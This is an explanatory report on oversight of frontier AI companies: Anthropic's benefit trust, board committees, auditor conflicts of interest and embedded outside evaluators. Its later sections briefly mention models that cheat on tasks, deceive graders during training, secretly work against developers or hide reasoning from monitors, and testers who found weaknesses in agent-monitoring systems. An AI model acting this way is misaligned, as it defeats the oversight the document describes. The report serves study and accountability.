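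The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the filing. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) identifies the four trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

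The trustees do not manage the company or set its strategy. If they thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they would have to persuade the directors to stop it. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace the ones they had elected, and the new majority could order a delay or dismiss the chief executive. This would be a slow way to stop a release planned for the following week.

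An empty seat can also weaken the trust. In early October, before the listing, the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats. One of those four had been vacant since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The chief executive could usually break a tie, so the trust's directors could lose a vote even if they all agreed.

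Since the listing, Anthropic's seven co-founders have controlled most other shareholder decisions through another special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote. It lets them elect the directors the trust does not choose. It lapses if the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Public investors split the remaining 49.9% of the vote, so they cannot force Anthropic to put profit first or to be more careful.

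### Who can overrule the trust

A trust protects the public much less if the company's insiders can dissolve it. It was unclear for years whether insiders could dissolve Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because the company had not published the trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In July 2026 Yoshino and Lemos still complained of "near-total opacity".

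loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the document that sets out each class of share. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent. But loops presumed that the unpublished trust agreement let a large majority of shareholders dissolve it.

Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). On that reading, the trust protects Anthropic's mission well against outside investors but poorly against a mistake the founders and employees make together. Anthropic's employees could help defeat the trust by voting, much as OpenAI's employees defeated its board by threatening to resign.

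Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trustees are distinguished, but none of the four built their reputation in AI safety, so they will often need someone else's help to judge whether a test result is alarming. Anthropic has given trustees its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release, and has consulted them on changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. It must also notify them before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. These arrangements are better than telling the trustees nothing, but Anthropic's own staff write the reports.

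The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board has two members, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from a stock exchange rule requiring an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

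The trust has not publicly overruled Anthropic's managers on a major safety decision. It may have had no reason to, or it may have influenced them in private. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees supported the change, opposed it or had no power to stop it. Anthropic could publish the trust agreement and the trustees' views on such decisions with little downside, and this would help to settle the question.

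### Borrowing protections from government agencies

Caputo proposes that AI companies protect their safety staff the way American law has traditionally protected independent agencies. Governors of the Federal Reserve, for example, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. The Federal Reserve also funds itself from interest on the securities it holds, so Congress cannot punish it by cutting its budget.

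Caputo would have OpenAI's board ratify appointments to the Safety Advisory Group and limit the grounds for removing its members. A separate fund, independent of the company's growth, would pay for their work. Caputo accepts that these changes would slow decisions and use money that could go to beneficial products, and still thinks outside regulation is necessary.

These protections would make it easier for safety researchers who depend on their salaries to report bad news. Under the 2024 arrangement, a chief executive could replace members of the advisory group who objected too often, or appoint more agreeable ones at the next yearly rotation. Longer terms would also let members build up experience. The reform requires few resources and addresses a weakness that a board-level committee cannot fix alone.

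Protecting members from removal would have made less difference in the cases that became public. Google abolished its whole council, which a rule against removing individual members would not have prevented. OpenAI's directors lost their seats because the company's staff were about to leave, and fixed terms for directors would not have kept the staff there. The members of Meta's Oversight Board already had secure jobs and a separate fund when Facebook gave them misleading information about its cross-check program.

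Protection from removal also depends on someone enforcing it. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, one of Caputo's examples of an independent agency, although a statute allowed removal only for cause. The commissioners could sue, but a company's safety staff might have no such right, particularly if the protection appeared only in an internal policy that the chief executive could rewrite. The protection would be stronger in an employment contract, or in a charter that the company could not amend without outside consent.

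A separate fund can pay the safety team's salaries for years whether or not the company grows, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest for the many staff and directors who own shares. If a delay would halve the value of those shares, they have a reason to oppose it even though their jobs are safe. Anthropic avoids this conflict for its trustees by giving them no financial stake, but it could hardly do the same for every engineer who knows about a problem.

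These boards, trusts and committees all rely mainly on the company's own engineers for information. A company can reduce that dependence by giving its safety committee the right to read any test result, question staff without a manager present and hire its own experts. Outside evaluators working inside the company could check what the committee is told.

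## Auditors chosen and paid by the company they audit

An outside auditor can check what a company's staff tell its board, but in many industries the company chooses and pays the auditor. Studies of factories, bonds and vehicle tests suggest this makes auditors more lenient, often without their noticing. An experiment in India found that the same auditors became far more honest when researchers changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work. Those changes would be harder to make in AI, where a few companies would buy most of the audits.

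### What honesty can cost an auditor

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault that its client wants to hide. If the auditor reports the fault, the client will hire someone else next year. If it keeps quiet, it keeps the client but risks exposure, which could bring lawsuits, the loss of its licence or the departure of other clients. An auditor that cares only about money has reason to be honest only if

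*p* × *L* ≥ *V*

where *p* is the chance of exposure, *L* is the loss if exposed, and *V* is the present value of the future fees from that client.

In an example with invented numbers, the fee is $1 million a year. Because money next year is worth less than money now, the auditor values each year's fee at 0.9 times the one before. All the future fees together are worth $1 million / (1 − 0.9), or $10 million. If the chance of exposure is 5%, exposure must cost the auditor more than $200 million for honesty to be the more profitable choice.

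| Case | Value of future fees | Loss needed to make honesty pay |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million a year, 5% chance of exposure | $10 million | $200 million |
| Chance of exposure rises to 20% | $10 million | $50 million |
| Client also buys $3 million a year of consulting | $40 million | $800 million |
| Client must change auditors after five years | $4.1 million | $82 million |
| Client can neither dismiss nor rehire the auditor | None | None |

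All these figures would shrink in proportion if we counted only the auditor's profit on the fees. They would also shrink if the client sometimes tolerated bad news. If it would leave only half the time, for example, the loss needed would fall by half. An auditor who fails the condition has to give up money to be honest, but many would report the fault however much they lost.

An auditor with many clients has more to lose from exposure. If exposure would drive all of them away, and each is worth the same, the auditor needs at least 1/*p* clients for honesty to be in its financial interest, where *p* is the chance of exposure. At a 5% chance, that is 20 clients. Some economists have therefore expected large accounting firms to resist pressure better than small ones. But Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, found the research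 on firm size inconclusive. One possible reason is that a partner's career can depend on a single account even when the firm's survival does not.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution and reports to the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The original rules let each plant hire and pay its own auditor. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for false reports.

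The safeguards did not work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that regulators, auditors and plants all said the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably making up their readings.

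Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
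3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the honesty of auditors in each group.

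| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

In the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors.

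About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants in the new system. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few plants in the old system had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

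Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This is probably because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme violations, so accurate reports gave only the dirtiest plants a strong reason to cut pollution. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's electricity made up over 70% of the regulator's responses to pollution at more than ten times the limit, but fewer than 10% of its responses to plants just over the limit.

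### What the trial cannot separate

The trial cannot show how much random assignment, central payment and repeated readings each contributed, because every plant in the new system got all three. But auditors in the new system began reporting noticeably higher pollution just when the bonuses started, which suggests that the bonuses helped, though something else may have changed between the two years.

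The parts also probably depend on one another. Auditors could accept a higher fee without doing better work if nobody repeated their readings. Repeating the readings would have less effect if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known to be lenient would still win business. An auditor assigned at random might still skip the measurements if the fee did not cover them. A government that copied only the central fund should not expect Gujarat's results.

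Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including the cost of cutting pollution, and produced benefits of about $7,300. In 2012 Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, a fixed fee and repeated readings, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. Under the permanent scheme, according to J-PAL, plants still pay for the audit, but the price is fixed. The trial lasted only two years, and its designers warn that the staff who repeat the readings might eventually collude with auditors.

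### When bond issuers began paying for ratings

A credit rating resembles an audit because an agency examines a borrower and investors rely on the grade it gives. The agencies Moody's and S&P used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and S&P followed in July 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. During the four-year gap, when only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by an average of a fifth of a rating category and no longer differed from Moody's. An increase of that size cut the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving it about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

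S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. The higher ratings were not necessarily wrong, since S&P may have been too strict when investors paid, but a general improvement in its methods would probably have affected other bonds too. Duflo and colleagues cite a later study that compared the ratings an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The gap was larger when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

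In *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (2011), Mählmann found that companies that had used a rating agency for longer received better ratings than otherwise similar companies but were no less likely to default. Investors seem to have partly recognised this, since they paid less for those companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

Ratings of mortgage securities, which pay investors from many people's home loans, did much greater damage. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry into the 2008 crisis, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 later lost it. Moody's employees testified that the company's culture changed after it sold shares to the public, and that it pushed staff to focus on revenue and market share. Duflo and colleagues also cite research on one agency whose internal monitoring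 team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that rated them for clients. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades, so at least some staff could see the risks better than the published ratings showed.

The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that ratings paid for by issuers are less biased than those paid for by investors or sponsored by government. It points out that even among mortgage securities, those with lower ratings defaulted more often over ten years, so the agencies ranked them in roughly the right order. But an agency can rank securities correctly and still rate nearly all of them too highly, and that mistake hurt investors who relied on a top rating.

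Payment by investors can cause bias too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which people acting as raters favoured results that suited their investor client. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating. Changing who pays therefore helps only if the new payer wants an accurate answer.

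### Bias without bad faith

Many lenient auditors may believe they are being fair, rather than making the calculated choice that the payment condition describes. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues call this gradual process "moral seduction". In their example, an auditor lets a client use an accounting method at the edge of the rules. The next year the client goes slightly further, and the auditor accepts it partly to justify the earlier decision. By the third year the auditor is approving a clear violation, and by the fourth both sides are hiding the violations. At each step the auditor can avoid an immediate argument with a familiar client by accepting a small risk of punishment years later.

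Auditors usually decide whether to accept the client's figures instead of producing their own. This makes it easier for them to favor the client, because people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested the effect on 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each auditor read five difficult, hypothetical cases. The researchers told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. Those told that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The difference is modest, but an imaginary client has much less influence than a real one, and no money was at stake. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had recently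 come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, and the consent form mentioned "bias".

In a second experiment, members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. They then gave the researchers a private estimate of its value and could earn extra money for accuracy. Independent experts valued the company at $14 million, while the average estimate was $17.6 million among sellers' advisers and $9.8 million among buyers' advisers. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by only about $0.1 million.

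Some of these advisers earned a flat fee and others earned more if their client did well, but the type of pay made no significant difference to their private estimates. A fixed fee may therefore do little to make auditors impartial if they still think of themselves as working for the company. Gujarat's reform changed this relationship as well as the fee, because the plant no longer chose the auditor. The adviser experiment had few participants, however, and they took a side before they were asked to be impartial, so it may exaggerate the problem for auditors who start out neutral.

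Lenient inspectors can also keep more business than strict ones, even if no inspector changes their standards. Raji and colleagues cite studies of car emissions tests, which found that owners were less likely to return to a testing station that had failed their car, so lenient stations keep more of their customers. Familiarity can also make inspectors lenient, as in the supplier audits mentioned earlier. Another study found that credit-rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with the client.

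### Remedies and their costs

Random assignment stops a company from shopping for an agreeable auditor. Its main drawback is that the auditor may know little about the company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's accounts, although this also gives the two sides more time to become friendly. Whoever assigns the auditors also needs protection from pressure, which is a good reason to let software make the choice, as Gujarat does.

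Paying auditors from a pooled fund prevents a company from rewarding a favorable report or withholding payment for a critical one. But somebody has to collect the money, set the fees and decide which auditors qualify. If an industry body controls the fund, several companies could influence the auditors instead of one.

Insurers could hire and pay the auditors instead. In 2006, Moore and colleagues discussed a proposal under which companies would no longer have to commission audits of their accounts, but would have to buy insurance against lawsuits over inaccurate accounts. The insurer would hire the auditor and would have to pay out if it missed a problem. Investors could judge from the premiums how much the insurer trusted the accounts. This works only for losses that the insurer covers. An insurer that excludes catastrophes caused by AI has little reason to pay someone to look for them.

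Rotating auditors limits how much future income each one can lose by being honest, and brings in someone with no past decisions to defend. The evidence for it is mixed. Raji and colleagues cite a study of American companies that had to change the partner leading their audit. The study found few benefits overall, but companies corrected their published accounts more often in the first two years after a change, perhaps because the new partner noticed old mistakes. Each new auditor must also spend time learning the company's systems. Gujarat's old three-year limit did not stop false reports, probably because plants could dismiss an auditor sooner and choose a lenient replacement.

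The 2006 paper recommended a stricter version, in which a company hires an audit firm for a fixed term of perhaps five years, cannot dismiss it during that term, and must then switch to a different firm. This is close to the last row of the table, where the auditor has no future fees to protect. The paper also recommended banning auditors from taking jobs with companies they audit, since the prospect of a job could influence an auditor as much as the prospect of another fee.

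Banning auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit addresses the consulting income in the table. By 1999, services other than auditing brought in 66% of the major accounting firms' revenue and 70% of their profits. A firm could underprice an audit to win this more profitable work. Raji and colleagues cite research finding that financial auditors did worse work when clients had expressed interest in buying other services from them later. Emissions-testing stations with more to sell were also more likely to pass cars that should have failed. But studies of whether consulting fees bias financial audits have had conflicting results. A ban also prevents a company from getting advice from the people who know its systems best, and it probably makes audits more expensive, because audit fees have to cover the full cost of the work.

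Disclosing the conflict is much cheaper, but it may not help. The 2006 paper cites experiments in which advisers gave more biased advice when they knew the recipient was aware of their conflict of interest. Recipients also find it hard to judge how much to discount such advice.

### When five companies buy all the audits

Under some proposals for overseeing technology companies, the companies would still pay their auditors. According to Raji and colleagues, the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, defined auditors as independent even though the platforms would choose and pay them. This arrangement is riskier for frontier AI because auditors have so few possible clients.

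Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors may care more about their reputation in a concentrated market, although they add that this has not reliably kept American audits honest. The argument fits a few large accounting firms with hundreds of clients each much better than it fits auditors with few clients. In the earlier example, an auditor with five equal clients would lose $50 million if exposure drove them all away. At a 5% chance of exposure, that is an expected loss of $2.5 million, far less than the $10 million it would lose by offending one client. The chance of exposure would have to reach 20% for the two losses to be equal. Threatening a larger fine would achieve little, because a small evaluator could not pay a $200 million penalty.

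An auditor that reports honestly on one developer could also lose the other four as clients. Each might prefer an auditor that had never embarrassed a client, even without agreeing on a boycott. The auditor would then be risking $50 million by reporting honestly, and would need to face a possible loss of $1 billion from staying silent to have a financial reason to report honestly.

An AI evaluator that takes no money from developers still depends on them for access to the next model. A pooled fund would therefore need to come with a legal right of access. Otherwise, a developer could punish an honest report by shutting the evaluator out.

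Having few clients makes a pooled fund easier to run, because a regulator could arrange five or six large audits a year without much bureaucracy. The companies could easily afford them. A 0.05% levy on a developer with $20 billion in revenue would raise $10 million. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could greatly expand AI auditing. They also list insurers, government-run funds and business customers in high-risk industries as possible payers, but recommend none of these yet because there is so little evidence beyond the Gujarat trial. In the meantime, they suggest standard contract terms that would make it harder for developers to shop for favourable auditors.

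Random assignment would be more difficult for AI audits because there are fewer auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of its trial. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that probably only a few hundred people worked full-time at organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Many of these organisations specialise in one subject, such as deception or biological weapons, so a regulator might have only two or three qualified teams to choose from. A random choice between two teams would still stop the developer from always picking the more lenient one.

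Rotating auditors creates particular problems in a market this small. An auditor that left one developer would probably move to a direct competitor, taking knowledge of its former client's secrets with it. It would also expect to return to the first developer after a few rotations, so it would still have a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

Repeating a random sample of the auditor's work may be the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy, because it requires neither a large pool of auditors nor a new source of fees for the main audit. The developer would have to preserve the exact model and safeguards that the auditor examined and let a second team rerun some of the tests, which would raise the chance of exposing a false or careless result. In Gujarat, the second team could measure the same chimney for the same pollutants, but an AI auditor's worst mistake may be failing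 to test for a danger at all. To catch that, the second team would need the freedom to design its own tests.

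## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

To design good tests, an auditor has to know how a company trained its model, which safeguards it uses and what has already gone wrong. Companies keep most of that information internal. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with access to its staff, models and records. Anthropic gave a team from METR nearly the same access as its own risk staff and waived any veto over what the team publishes. OpenAI agreed to shorter projects on narrower questions. Both companies chose their own evaluators and are not required to keep them.

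### What an evaluator needs to see

Anyone with an ordinary account can test a public chatbot by asking it for help with a cyberattack and recording whether it refuses. But a refusal does not show what the model could do if someone got around its filters, and outsiders cannot test the models that a company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most outside assessments still relied on public information and public products.

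Evaluators can learn more from special versions of a model and from its raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final version, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. A version with fewer restrictions helps testers separate what a model can do from what its filters block. The raw reasoning can show whether the model cheated on a task or suspected it was being tested.

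The evaluator also needs to test the version that customers will use. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards and that its own testing had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with considerable expertise, could not properly test the final configuration. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's own account of the fix.

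Even unlimited testing of a finished model leaves some questions unanswered. An evaluator needs training records and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages) to find out whether training rewarded the model for deceiving its graders. The evaluator also needs internal messages and interviews with staff to find out whether managers ignored a warning. Brundage and colleagues would also give auditors access to governance records, the model's internal workings and information on how the company divides its computing power. They warn against judging a whole company by one of its parts. A model could pass every test even if the company left its weights easy to steal.

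An evaluator with full access to a company could still wrongly call a model safe, because access does not solve the scientific problems of evaluation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that test results are hard to apply outside the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that groups of interacting agents add many more sources of error.

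### What each level of assurance leaves on trust

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusions. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What readers still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly one AI system, relying heavily on information from the company | That the information is accurate and complete, and that nothing elsewhere in the company undermines the result |
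| 2 | More confidential information, and risks across the company | Some of the company's statements |
| 3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | That the company has not carried out a well-hidden deception |
| 4 | The same range, closely enough to rule out any deception that would matter | The auditor's own skill and honesty |

Level 1 was the highest level anyone in AI had reached by January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommended it as a starting point for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They considered levels 3 and 4 technically and organisationally impossible for now.

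An embedded evaluator could plausibly reach level 2, because it can check managers' statements against company records. Employee-like access would not be enough for level 4, since a company can hide a project from most of its employees too.

Embedding also helps because audits at every level go out of date. A developer can change a model, its safeguards or the surrounding software within days of an audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind every conclusion, and want the conclusion to lapse when one of those assumptions stops being true. An evaluator still working inside the company is more likely to notice when that happens.

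### The September pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether its training methods were producing models that behave as intended. Anthropic committed to giving this access immediately, whatever its competitors did.

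The pledge was the first step in a plan to slow down the whole industry. That would be easier if companies could confirm that their rivals were slowing down too. Amodei argued that embedded evaluators could check in detail whether a company was following the practices it described.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord that committed them to much less.

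### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Faculty would test models and their safeguards, partly by attacking them to find weaknesses, and assess whether the models behaved as intended. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, which Accenture describes as money for AI safety rather than as the price of an audit.

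The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models. Accenture makes money by helping other companies adopt AI, so a report that Claude was unsafe could hurt Accenture's sales. For the payment condition, this business adds to the future income the evaluator would risk by being honest.

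Accenture's size may partly offset this. The firm has roughly 9,000 clients and $70 billion in yearly revenue, so it could afford to lose Anthropic, although the people who run the Anthropic account may depend on it much more than the firm does.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now. It would prefer that the money eventually come from the state or a pooled fund, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. The agreement is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

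An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture would have trouble meeting that standard. It would also have trouble meeting the one Anthropic itself set out in October, which says evaluators should own no shares in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Faculty has tested models for several leading laboratories, and its work is valuable because it may well find faults that Anthropic missed. But a clean report from Accenture should reassure the public less than one from an evaluator without these ties.

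### METR's terms at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. They have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

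Customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture are off limits to the embedded METR team. The first two exclusions are ordinary, but withholding architectural details could matter to a safety assessment, because a model's design can affect how easily anyone can monitor it. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with its competitors could leak these details. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company says it generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when an assessment requires them. The team also cannot share what it learns with other METR researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on separate projects.

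These worries have some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems for weaknesses. The key only gave access to models that were already public, and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a stricter confidentiality agreement. Anthropic could share information about its architecture this way instead of excluding it by default.

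METR can publish its own conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was cut.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom than METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only organisation in it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's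 August risk report, and Anthropic has said it may give SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. Moving evaluators up a tier could reward good work, but it also gives those in the first tier a reason to avoid offending the company.

Anthropic did not offer METR these terms from the start. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Someone familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The publicity may have strengthened METR's position, although the two sides could have already settled the terms by then.

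METR is more financially independent than Accenture. Anthropic planned for nonprofits such as METR to pay for their own embedded work, and METR said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Accenture expects to spend nearly three times that amount each year.

METR has also been willing to publish findings that are awkward for Anthropic. It released its review of the company's AI research threshold in November, while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what METR had seen for an earlier review of the same subject: five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each place where confidential evidence influenced its conclusions, so readers can tell which parts they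 cannot check themselves.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners work for an agency with legal powers, so a bank cannot remove them. Anthropic could withdraw METR's access, although it has made public promises and would have to explain the decision publicly.

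### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Under the terms quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, the assessors can see some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on the project, such as source code, training data, saved versions of models and monitoring systems.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, has the broadest of the four projects. Six people will spend four months testing four claims about whether OpenAI's models secretly work against their developers:

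1. Training did not reward this behaviour.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. OpenAI's monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo needs to test the claims together. For instance, the third claim is only as convincing as the fourth, because a lack of recorded attempts is weak evidence if a model could hide its reasoning from the monitors.

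METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model tries many approaches and receives rewards for successful ones. METR can set its own priorities within that run and examine failures that OpenAI's monitors may have missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a much broader survey. The two have provisionally agreed on a second project, which would test OpenAI's monitoring systems, but they have not agreed on its scope.

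Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI, will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan a longer project in early 2027, covering how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to improve safety. It will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it might still sell to OpenAI one day, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

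These agreements fall well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. The projects are short, the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can speak to. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job Amodei gave embedded evaluators. OpenAI says, fairly, that the agreements fulfill the White House accord, but they do not keep Altman's earlier promise. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could still expand the access.

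Narrow projects can be useful because a company can fix the weaknesses that testers find, even if the testers see nothing else. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks and with similar results. But a tester who has seen only the monitoring system cannot assure the public that the company as a whole is careful.

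### The two sets of terms compared

The table applies the six questions about control to the most extensive arrangement at each company.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | No common standard exists; METR gives its own judgement of risks, incidents and practices | No common standard exists; Apollo tests four agreed claims |
| Who chooses and pays? | Anthropic chose METR, which uses its own funds | OpenAI chose Apollo |
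| Who sets scope and access? | METR can investigate most subjects, with three exclusions | OpenAI and Apollo agreed the scope; OpenAI selects the staff and can withhold information |
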